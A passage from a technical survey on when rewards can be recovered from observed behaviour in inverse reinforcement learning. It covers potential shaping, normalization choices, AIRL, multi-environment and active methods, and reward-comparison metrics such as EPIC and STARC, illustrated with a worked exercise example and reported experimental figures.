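Suppose the expert follows the softmax model, the analyst knows the dynamics and the discount, and the record is long enough to give the policy exactly. Then two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same policy if and only if some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

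$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

This is Magnac and Thesmar's result from 2002, which Cao and colleagues proved for agents with an entropy bonus. Kang gives a short proof of one direction, and the other follows from a single subtraction.

First, suppose the equation holds, and let $Q_2$ and $V_2$ solve the soft Bellman equations for $r_2$. Try $Q_1 = Q_2 + \Phi$ for the other reward. Adding $\Phi(s)$ to every Q-value in a state raises the log-sum-exp by the same amount, so $V_1 = V_2 + \Phi$. Then

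$$r_1 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_1] = r_2 + \Phi - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_2] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi] = Q_2 + \Phi = Q_1,$$

so the guess solves the equations for $r_1$, and they have only one solution. The softmax depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so the policy is the same.

Now suppose instead that the policies agree. Then $Q_1 - V_1 = \log \pi = Q_2 - V_2$. Replacing each $Q$ with $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ and rearranging gives the equation in the theorem, with $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$.

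Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining $n$ numbers are the values of the states, which the analyst can set freely. For the exercising person, one of the two free numbers is harmless because it adds the same constant to every reward. The other is how much better or worse a fit day is than an unfit one.

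The theorem applies to every algorithm, so removing the inner loop does not change the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Rust's nested loops, the merged methods and the policy-first methods differ in how they select a reward from that set. In a merged method, the choice may depend on a penalty on the size of the reward or on a neural network's initial weights. A policy-first method cannot return a reward until the analyst specifies a normalization, which at least makes the choice visible.

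The analyst must also know the discount. If resting has reward zero, the exercising person's reward for exercising on a fit day is $0.405 - 0.693\gamma$. This is negative at the discount of 0.9 used so far, but positive for any discount below 0.585. From the same behaviour, the analyst would therefore infer that a patient person dislikes exercising when fit and that an impatient person likes it.

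### Two people with the same habits

A different normalization can reverse the answer even at a discount of 0.9. Suppose that the two rewards in each state sum to zero, instead of resting having reward zero. Adding up $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the two actions gives

$$2V(s) = -\log \pi(\text{exercise} \mid s) - \log \pi(\text{rest} \mid s) + 0.9\,\big(V(\text{fit}) + V(\text{unfit})\big).$$

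The last term is the same in both states. The logarithms come to 1.427 on a fit day and 1.833 on an unfit day, so a fit day is now worth half the difference, 0.203, less than an unfit one. On a fit day, the reward for exercising must exceed the reward for resting by 0.588, which is the log-odds of 0.405 plus $0.9 \times 0.203$ to make up for the less valuable day that follows. This gap is split evenly between the two actions.

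| | Exercise, unfit | Rest, unfit | Exercise, fit | Rest, fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting has reward zero | $-2.010$ | $0$ | $-0.218$ | $0$ |
| Rewards in each state sum to zero | $-0.602$ | $0.602$ | $0.294$ | $-0.294$ |

Both rewards produce the observed policy. Under the first, computed earlier, a fit person exercises for the sake of later days. Under the second, a fit person enjoys exercising and does it even though the next day is slightly worse.

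Suppose fitness then stops depending on what the person does, so only today's reward affects the choice. The first reward predicts exercise on 45% of fit days and 12% of unfit days, and the second predicts 64% and 23%. The same figures apply if the dynamics stay as they were but the person stops caring about the future.

The disagreement is about whether resting is as pleasant when fit as when unfit. Let $x$ be the reward for resting on a fit day minus the reward for resting on an unfit day. After the change, the log-odds of exercising on a fit day are $-0.218 - 0.9x$, so the fit person prefers exercise when $x$ is below about $-0.24$. The first normalization assumes that $x$ is zero, and the second implies that it is $-0.896$. An analyst could perhaps learn something about $x$ by asking the person, but not from more records of the same kind.

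This is consistent with the 1999 result of Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Their shaping term depends on the state that actually comes next, so its average changes with the dynamics. The table gives one number for each state and action, which includes an average over next states under the old dynamics. Once the dynamics change, the difference between the two rewards is no longer potential shaping.

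### Uses that tolerate the ambiguity

Many uses of a reward don't require the analyst to settle any of this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the answer that someone wants to compute from it. The data are enough if

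$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if any two rewards that the data cannot separate also give the same answer. Computing the best policy for the original environment passes this test, because shaping doesn't change it.

Rewards that fit the same behaviour also give the same prediction of how a person will respond to a known bonus. Suppose the exercising person receives a bonus of 1 unit of reward for each day of exercise. The bonus adds the same amount to both rows of the table, so their difference is still potential shaping. Both rows predict that exercise rises to 54% of unfit days and 88% of fit days. A company that only wants to predict the effect of a coupon of known value can therefore use any reward that fits, provided that the coupon doesn't change where actions lead.

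Predictions under different dynamics or a different discount fail the test, as does the statement that the person likes to exercise when fit. Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an object inherits its ambiguity, so if a policy is too ambiguous for some purpose, any Q-values, rewards or summaries derived from it alone are too ambiguous as well.

Another ambiguity arises when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin. Winning may be worth $+1$ and losing $-1$, or both may be worth nothing. A bet is worth zero on average under either reward, so the gambler bets equally often. If the coin becomes biased and the gambler wins 60% of the time, a bet is worth 0.2 on average under the first reward and still nothing under the second.

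### Normalizing, then moving the reward

For uses that fail the test, the most direct remedy is to supply the missing numbers from outside knowledge, as the anchor action and the zero-sum condition do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also allows a condition on long-run value, which fixes the reward just as an anchor does. If a hospital knows the expected total outcome $h(s)$ for patients in each state $s$ under standard care $\mu$, then the average reward in state $s$ under that care must be $h(s)$ minus the discounted expected value of $h$ one step later.

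For present behaviour, the anchor assumption is a normalization and not a restriction, as Kang says, because every policy that gives each action some probability still has a reward that fits. But when an analyst uses the reward to predict behaviour after a change, "resting has reward zero in every state" becomes a factual claim about the person, and the difference between 45% and 64% shows how much can depend on it. Changing the normalization doesn't require a new estimate of the policy, so the analyst can easily repeat a prediction under several plausible normalizations. In the example, the prediction for exercise on unfit days stays below a quarter under both normalizations, while the prediction for fit days is below half under one and above half under the other.

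Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to use a reward in a new environment after the analyst has chosen a normalization. The obvious procedure estimates the reward from the expert's records, then solves the new control problem with it. Any error remaining from the first stage carries directly into the second. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, in a way that keeps a small remaining error in the first from directly affecting the answer in the second. Errors in the estimated dynamics still affect both procedures.

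Both procedures have modest guarantees. The bound on the squared error of the new Q-values shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data from each environment. The bound on the policy's loss depends on the unsquared error, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The main analysis also assumes that the expert's policy is known.

Hao and colleagues tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They took "no treatment" as the anchor and changed how patients respond in the new environment. With 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment, solving the equations jointly cut the squared error of the Q-values from 5.41 to 3.17 and of the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A third version, which starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction,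 matched the joint method's policy loss, although its reward had a squared error of 18.6 compared with 4.8 for the joint method. A policy that performs well in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is accurate. None of these procedures can correct a wrong anchor, because they all estimate the reward that the anchor selects.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

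If the analyst doesn't know any of the rewards, they can restrict the form of the reward instead. The usual restriction is that the person cares only about which state they are in. Fu, Luo and Levine built AIRL around it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, but it gives the classifier a particular form:

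$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. Training is meant to make $g$ the reward and have $h$ absorb the shaping. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere. In GAIL this left a constant reward, but here it implies that $e^f = \pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the log policy, which behavioural cloning would also give. Anything beyond the log policy has to come from splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$.

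The split works if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state. The log policy is then $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Write $\Delta = h - V$ for the error in the shaping part. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$g(s) - r(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma \Delta(s')$$

for every state $s'$ that can follow $s$. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so $\Delta$ must be equal at any two states that can follow the same state. If chains of such pairs link all the states, $\Delta$ is constant and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. The linking condition is called decomposability.

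This condition fails for a piece on a chessboard that must move one square up, down or sideways at every step. Every move changes the colour of the piece's square, so no chain links white squares to black ones. With a discount of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 0.9 from that of every black one changes none of the piece's choices. If the rules later allow the piece to stand still, the altered reward will favour keeping it on a white square. Observing a piece that could already stand still would have revealed the difference between the two rewards.

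*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different test, on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities between states. It requires the rank of $P - I$ to be one less than the number of states, so that only a constant function has the same expected value after a step as before it. The paper describes cases that meet the linking condition but fail this test. A matrix can also pass the test when the linking condition fails. This happens if the chessboard piece can reach every square, and the difference between colours stays hidden, so the test does not seem able to replace the linking condition.

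Rewards are harder to recover when outcomes depend on chance. AIRL's score depends on which state happened to come next, while the log policy doesn't, so the two may never match exactly. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that averages over next states with a learned model, and notes that this does not make the reward unique. Suppose, for example, that a person can be poor, comfortable or rich. Each year they either play safe, which makes them comfortable, or gamble, which makes them poor or rich with equal chance. Rewards of $-1$, 0 and 1 for the three conditions average 0 under both choices, so someone with these preferences behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about money.

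Fu, Luo and Levine also prove a converse, that a learned reward which gives the right policy under every possible dynamics must depend only on the state. This strongest kind of transfer requires a state-only reward, but a person's actual reward may also depend on actions. The exercising person's does, since no state-only reward reproduces both 20% and 60%. Even where a state-only reward fits, the fit could be a coincidence, because a reward that also depends on actions would fit just as well.

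### Rewards that seldom change

Behaviour near a deadline helps to tell the rewards apart because there is less future to consider. If the exercising person knew that nothing after today would count, they would have a 45% chance of exercising on a fit day under one reward and a 64% chance under the other, as in the transfer example. A record of final days would therefore separate the two rewards, provided the person's tastes don't change on the final day. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which a reward that stays the same over time can be recovered from an episode of fixed length.

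Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that the reward is constant over time. If the reward may differ at every step, each step adds another free number per state, so they look for the reward that fits the policy with the fewest changes over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, using binary search to find the longest stretch that a single reward can explain before starting a new stretch. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

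A second version assumes that the rewards at all steps are combinations of a few unknown features, so a matrix with each step's reward as a column has low rank. Minimizing rank exactly is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier convex problem instead. They report that, in small grid worlds, the recovered rewards are easier to interpret and transfer better than those from earlier methods.

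Both versions select simple explanations, which is reasonable when a task has distinct phases but is a guess about psychology when the subject is a person. A person's moods may change daily, and choosing the simplest reward would then mean attributing the resulting behaviour to a stable goal. Minimising the number of changes also may not identify a single reward. When several constant rewards explain the same stretch of behaviour, the algorithm just picks one.

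### Watching the same reward in different environments

A second environment can supply the missing numbers without any assumption about the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant if the two discounts differ, or if the dynamics differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states plainly when this fails. The true reward stays hidden if shaping it in one environment and shaping it in the other can lead to the same wrong reward, that is, if

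$$\Phi(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big] = \Psi(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2\big[\Psi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

for some $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ that are not constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describe environments for which no such pair exists as value-distinguishing.

The second person from the earlier example, for whom exercise works only half the time, provides such a test. If resting has reward zero, the shared reward predicts the 15% and 51% given there. The zero-sum reward predicts 22% and 63%. For these two environments, the equation above leaves only constants, so with enough data the second person's record determines the reward completely. The data would also rule out both candidates if neither were right.

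Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't always narrow down the reward. Moving the obstacles on a chessboard changes the dynamics, but every move still takes the agent to a square of the opposite colour, so behaviour on these boards can't reveal the difference in reward between white and black squares.

The crucial assumption is that the reward is the same. If two people differ in both tastes and circumstances, the method will attribute the whole difference in their policies to circumstances. Using records of one person before and after a change in circumstances avoids comparing different people, but the change may also have altered that person's tastes.

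### Choosing where to watch

In a laboratory, the researcher may be able to choose the environments. Amin and colleagues showed in 2017 that an observer who sets the tasks can identify the reward if each task reveals the expert's full policy. Buening and colleagues later designed environments to expose weaknesses in the current reward estimate. Their method worked in experiments but had no guarantees. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for choosing from a fixed list of environments.

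They assume a softmax expert with a known level of randomness and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They measure the information in an environment by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each direction of the weights. Changes in shaping directions don't affect the behaviour, so they provide no information. The procedure has two phases.

1. Cycle through all the environments until the reward estimate is roughly right.
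2. From then on, ask for demonstrations in the environment that would reveal most about whatever the data so far have left uncertain, and update the estimate each time.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss from using the estimated reward in an environment $P$ is, apart from logarithms and constants, at most

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

$d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list of environments can reveal, $d_\star$ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the first term, which does not depend on how many environments are on the list. The second term is zero for environments on the list. For other environments, $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much good behaviour depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. A better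 list can reduce $g_\perp(P)$, but more demonstrations can't.

The first phase is the weak part of the theory. Its required length grows with the number of environments and depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the rounds. In their experiments it mostly wasted demonstrations. They generated lists of 10 random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, collected 100 demonstrations, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The environments on a list differed from one another either evenly or unevenly. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

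| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helps most when a few environments are much more informative than the rest. When all are about equally informative, cycling through them does nearly as well. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy on both kinds of list, which is a reason for caution about the transfer argument for rewards.

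In a second test, the expert walked through 100 small mazes in which one of three goals might be worth more than another. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals the expert could not reach. When such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. A person's choices show their immediate preferences most clearly when those choices don't affect the future. In the exercise example, the two candidate rewards differ by 12 percentage points on fit days when exercise works half the time, and by 20 points when it never works.

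The experts in these tests were all simulated and followed the softmax model exactly. Villin and colleagues prove that a wrong assumption about the expert adds error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum. Their method also brings back the inner loop, because each new estimate requires solving a control problem for every environment used so far. This computation is manageable in a maze of 49 squares. When the expert is a person, the harder requirement is to place them in one altered environment after another while their tastes stay the same.

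## Testing a recovered reward

Most analysts have to judge a recovered reward using existing records and simulators. They can check whether the reward reproduces choices held out from fitting, whether a new agent trained on it behaves as intended, whether it predicts behaviour after the dynamics change, and whether it ranks good and bad episodes correctly. A reward can pass some of these checks and fail others.

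### Held-out choices

The easiest check is to fit the reward on some episodes and predict the choices in the rest, but counting correct guesses is a weak way to score it. A state-only reward for the exercising person predicts exercise on a third of days in either state, so its best guess is always rest, which is right 67% of the time. Guessing the likelier action under the true policy is right only 73% of the time. The fault is much easier to see when predicted and actual exercise rates are compared separately for unfit days (33% against 20%) and fit days (33% against 60%).

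A cloned policy with the same inputs is a useful benchmark. If cloning predicts clearly better, the form of the reward or the choice model is too restrictive. If both predict badly, the records may leave out something the person responds to, such as the weather, or the person's choices may just vary.

Passing this check is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct, because rewards that differ only by potential shaping lead to identical predictions. The held-out episodes also visit much the same states as the training episodes, so the check can't detect errors in other states.

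### A new agent trained from scratch

Many methods produce a policy together with the reward. A stricter check is to discard that policy and train a new one on the finished reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran this check in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall. The table gives the average true reward over nine training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

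| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | $-5.19$ | $-6.59$ |
| Learned from reward labels | – | $-5.47$ | $-6.30$ |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | – | $-5.57$ | $-5.04$ |
| AIRL, states only | $-5.43$ | $-27.3$ | $-22.7$ |
| AIRL, states and actions | $-5.05$ | $-30.7$ | $-29.0$ |

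AIRL learned a good policy alongside each of the two rewards, but neither reward could train another good policy. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the paths their own policies took but wrong on the paths an untrained policy tries. Scores for the original policies would not have revealed this failure, and most of the comparisons of merged methods described earlier report scores of this kind.

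McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a relearning failure. For rewards learned from human preferences, they found that its severity can depend on the design of the reward model, the mix of trajectories in the data and the length of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents on rewards that its method had repaired. The repaired rewards mostly still worked, but in a glucose-monitoring task the new policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps. That is sensible advice for getting a good policy, but a reward describes a person's goal poorly if optimizing it harder leads to worse behaviour.

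Retraining can fail because the reward is wrong or because the reinforcement-learning algorithm failed. Training the same algorithm on a reward known to be good helps distinguish the two. Retraining can also succeed even when the reward is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

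### Behaviour after the dynamics change

Moving the wall in the maze exposes this kind of error. Policies trained in the original maze run into the moved wall, so a good score in the changed maze has to come from the reward. The reward learned from comparisons scored better than the true reward, which shows that these scores also depend on how well the training happened to go.

Testing a reward in one altered environment does not establish that it transfers. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on an expert's transitions in simple grid worlds. Adding a second goal block distorted one model's outputs, but an agent trained on those outputs still behaved well. They describe another change, adding an object that destroys the goal, where an agent trained on a learned reward would go to the object and earn nothing. They conclude that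 learned rewards sometimes work only by luck.

When the expert is a person, the analyst needs records from after the change. If exercise begins to work only half the time, the two candidate rewards for the exercising person predict exercise on 51% and 63% of fit days. With records of about 70 fit days, these predictions would be two standard errors apart. If neither prediction is right, the normalization, the discount or the estimated dynamics may be wrong, or the person's tastes may have changed.

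### Ranking whole episodes

An analyst can also add up the recovered reward along recorded episodes and compare the totals with those from the true reward, or with a ranking by people who watched the episodes. This requires no training. Gleave and colleagues compute the correlation between the two sets of totals and show how shaping can distort it.

Over a long episode, potential shaping changes the total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting state. Suppose the exercising person rests every day. With the reward that sets resting to zero, the total is 0 from either start. With the reward whose values in each state sum to zero, the total is 6.02 when the person starts unfit and 5.12 when they start fit. The two rewards rank the starting states differently, even though they rank all plans from the same start identically. In a simple task with random starts, this effect produced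 a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Episodes should therefore share a starting state, and short ones should share a final state too. But if the person can say whether they would rather be fit or unfit while resting, comparing episodes with different starting states could help choose the normalization. The set should also include several kinds of bad episodes. A reward that is accurate only near expert states may correctly rate random behaviour below expert behaviour but still overrate a mistake that neither the expert nor a random policy makes.

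### EPIC: comparing with a known reward

In simulators the true reward is usually available, so researchers can compare the recovered reward to it without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work because equivalent rewards can have very different values. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which has three steps.

1. Remove shaping. Replace each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with
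$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$
where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent draws from chosen distributions of states and actions. Shaping adds $\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$ to the first term, and the next two terms cancel it.
2. Remove scale by computing the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
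3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

The correlations that Chen and colleagues reported for their loop-free method skip the first step.

EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so the result depends on which transitions the analyst includes. In the exercise example, the two candidate rewards are at distance zero when the analyst gives equal weight to the four transitions that can happen. Adding the four that cannot happen, such as exercising and being unfit the next day, raises the distance to 0.36. The larger distance is a useful warning, since those transitions could become possible later.

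But a learned reward isn't trained on transitions that never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the known dynamics when it removes shaping.

Too little coverage causes the opposite problem, making a bad reward look close to the true one. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true reward except for a large bonus near a spot behind the wall. Random behaviour rarely visits that spot, and the expert almost never does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on the expert's, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which gets around the wall and then strays. New agents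 trained on Mirage scored $-30.4$, as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards.

Averages weighted by the data can hide errors in the same way. In the sepsis experiments of Hao and colleagues, two methods estimated the values from which they compute rewards with nearly the same average error, about 0.083. But for the "no treatment" action, which had little weight in the average, one method's error was 489 and the other's was 122. Because that action was the anchor, the error spread to every other reward.

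EPIC also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, whatever the dynamics:

$$J(\pi_A, R_A) - J(\pi_B, R_A) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for the two rewards, and $K$ measures how poorly the coverage distribution matches the transitions those policies make. With all eight transitions in the exercise example, $K$ is 8 and the limit is about 470, although no policy could lose more than about 20. The limit would be informative only if the distance were below about 0.016.

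### STARC: distance in one environment

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that use the dynamics from the start. The name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison. A typical distance in the family works as follows.

1. Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its values $V^\pi$ under the reward, and replace the reward with
$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$
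2. Divide the result by its size, for example the square root of the sum of squares.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

The first step also averages over next states, so it makes two rewards the same if they differ only in how they divide a bet's average value between winning and losing. The new rewards average to zero under $\pi$ in every state, so this step is the kind of normalization that policy-first methods use.

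Take "always rest" as the fixed policy for the exercising person. Under the reward that makes resting zero, this policy has value zero in both states, so the first step changes nothing. Under the zero-sum reward, its value is 6.019 from an unfit day and 5.123 from a fit one. The first step turns the reward for exercising when unfit into

$$-0.602 - 6.019 + 0.9 \times 5.123 = -2.010,$$

and the reward for exercising when fit into $0.294 - 0.1 \times 5.123 = -0.218$. Both rewards for resting become zero. These are exactly the numbers of the first reward, so the STARC distance is zero.

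Yet if fitness stops depending on what the person does, the first reward predicts exercise on 45% of fit days and the second on 64%. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order *under the dynamics used in the first step*, so it doesn't guarantee transfer to other dynamics. Recalculating with the changed dynamics gives a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be applied, which works if the analyst knows them or can sample from them.

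The second step also removes differences in scale, so the STARC distance between a reward and its double is zero. Under the softmax model, however, doubling the first reward changes the predicted rate of exercise from 20% to 4% on unfit days and from 60% to 57% on fit days. Someone who wants to predict a person's choices therefore needs to know the reward's scale as well.

Within one environment, STARC has stronger guarantees than EPIC. Suppose the second reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then, for some constant $U$,

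$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected total under the first reward. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some pair of policies really would produce a large loss. EPIC has no such lower limit, and it can be positive between rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

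In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a robot-arm task with continuous states, which required estimating the distance from samples, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 instead of zero. The estimate for a random reward was higher, at 1.38, so the estimates can rank rewards even when their size is unreliable.

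Outside benchmarks, the true reward is unknown, so a recovered reward can't be checked against it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different techniques and trusting a reward more if it falls in a large cluster of similar ones. But agreement is informative only if the techniques could have disagreed. Methods that share a choice model and a normalization will converge on the same reward whether or not it is the person's actual reward.

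### How much is sampling error

Even when the model is correct, estimates from a finite record are uncertain. The policy-first methods make it easy to train a classifier, treat its log probabilities as exact and compute whatever the study needs from them. A flexible classifier reduces noise but introduces some systematic error, for example by pulling the probabilities of rare choices toward the average. This error can shrink more slowly than the random error as the record grows, so a conventional confidence interval can become narrow around the wrong value.

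The remedy in van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, is to estimate the bias from the data and subtract it. For the value of a fixed policy $\pi$, with the log policy as the reward, the corrected estimate is

$$\underbrace{\overline{\hat V(s_0)}}_{\text{plug-in}} + \overline{\hat\rho(s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)} + \overline{\hat\rho(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}\Big(\log\hat\pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\hat V(s') - \hat Q(s,a)\Big)}.$$

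Bars denote averages over the data, and hats denote estimates. $\rho$ is how much more often, with discounting, $\pi$ visits a state than the recorded behaviour does. The second term corrects for errors in the estimated policy, and the third corrects for errors in the Q-values.

A single unfit day with no future shows how the second term reduces the error. The person exercises with probability 0.2, so the log policy gives exercising a reward of $-1.609$. If the classifier estimates 0.25, the plug-in answer is $-1.386$, off by 0.223. For the policy "exercise", the ratio in the second term is $1/0.25 = 4$ on days when the person exercised and 0 on the others. The ratio averages 0.8, so the correction is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. The corrected answer is $-1.586$, off by 0.023, about a tenth of the original error.

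The remaining error depends on squares and products of the estimation errors, so the classifier's error only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes. The other estimates must meet similar conditions. The analyst trains the classifier on some episodes and computes the averages on others so that overfitting does not bias the correction.

The theory gives valid intervals for several kinds of quantity:

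- differences in value between policies under the same dynamics and discount, without any normalization
- the gain or loss in reward when the person loses an option and adapts to the change
- policy values under a normalized reward
- coefficients that summarize a normalized reward, such as the replacement cost in Rust's bus model.

It doesn't give an interval for the reward at a single point of a continuous state space, because the theory applies only to quantities that average over states.

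Van der Laan and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with four actions and two continuous state variables, repeating each simulation 300 times. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value.

| Quantity | Episodes | Bias, plug-in | Bias, corrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
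| | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Value after the agent adapts to a change | 2,500 | 0.115 | $-0.028$ | 90.0% |
| | 5,000 | 0.083 | $-0.013$ | 91.3% |
| | 10,000 | 0.064 | $-0.009$ | 94.3% |

For the fixed policy, the plug-in bias grew with more data, reaching 1.7 and 2.2 standard deviations at 10,000 episodes. With biases that large, ordinary 95% intervals around the estimates would contain the truth only about 60% and 40% of the time. The corrected intervals came much closer to 95% coverage, though some were slightly too narrow in the smaller samples.

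The method was also applied to 731 episodes of illness among American workers, taken from a 1987 survey. Each day, a worker chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.95, the method predicts that barring doctor visits in the first three days would reduce the discounted number of visits by 0.225 per episode, with an interval from 0.197 to 0.253. An economist's 1998 analysis also predicted a reduction, but both results come from models rather than from observing a real restriction.

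The same restriction *raises* the estimated policy value by 0.379, with an interval from 0.285 to 0.473. This does not mean the workers would be better off, because the measure counts only the reward and leaves out the entropy bonus, which economists interpret as the unseen daily reasons for a choice. For example, suppose an unfit person faces a single day with no future, where resting is worth zero and exercising is worth $-1.386$, which reproduces the 20% rate of exercise. Banning exercise raises the person's average reward by 0.28 but lowers their full value, which includes the entropy bonus, by 0.22.

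These intervals also treat the discount as known. With "work and see no doctor" as the anchor, the estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness is 0.18 at a discount of 0.90, with an interval from $-0.08$ to 0.43. At a discount of 0.99, it is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. The intervals are also valid only if the softmax model is right. If people choose in some other way, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

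## Choosing a model of how the person decides

Every method needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Most methods described so far use the softmax choice model, which treats departures from the best action as noise. In this model, people make mistakes more often when less is at stake, and their most frequent action always has the highest Q-value.

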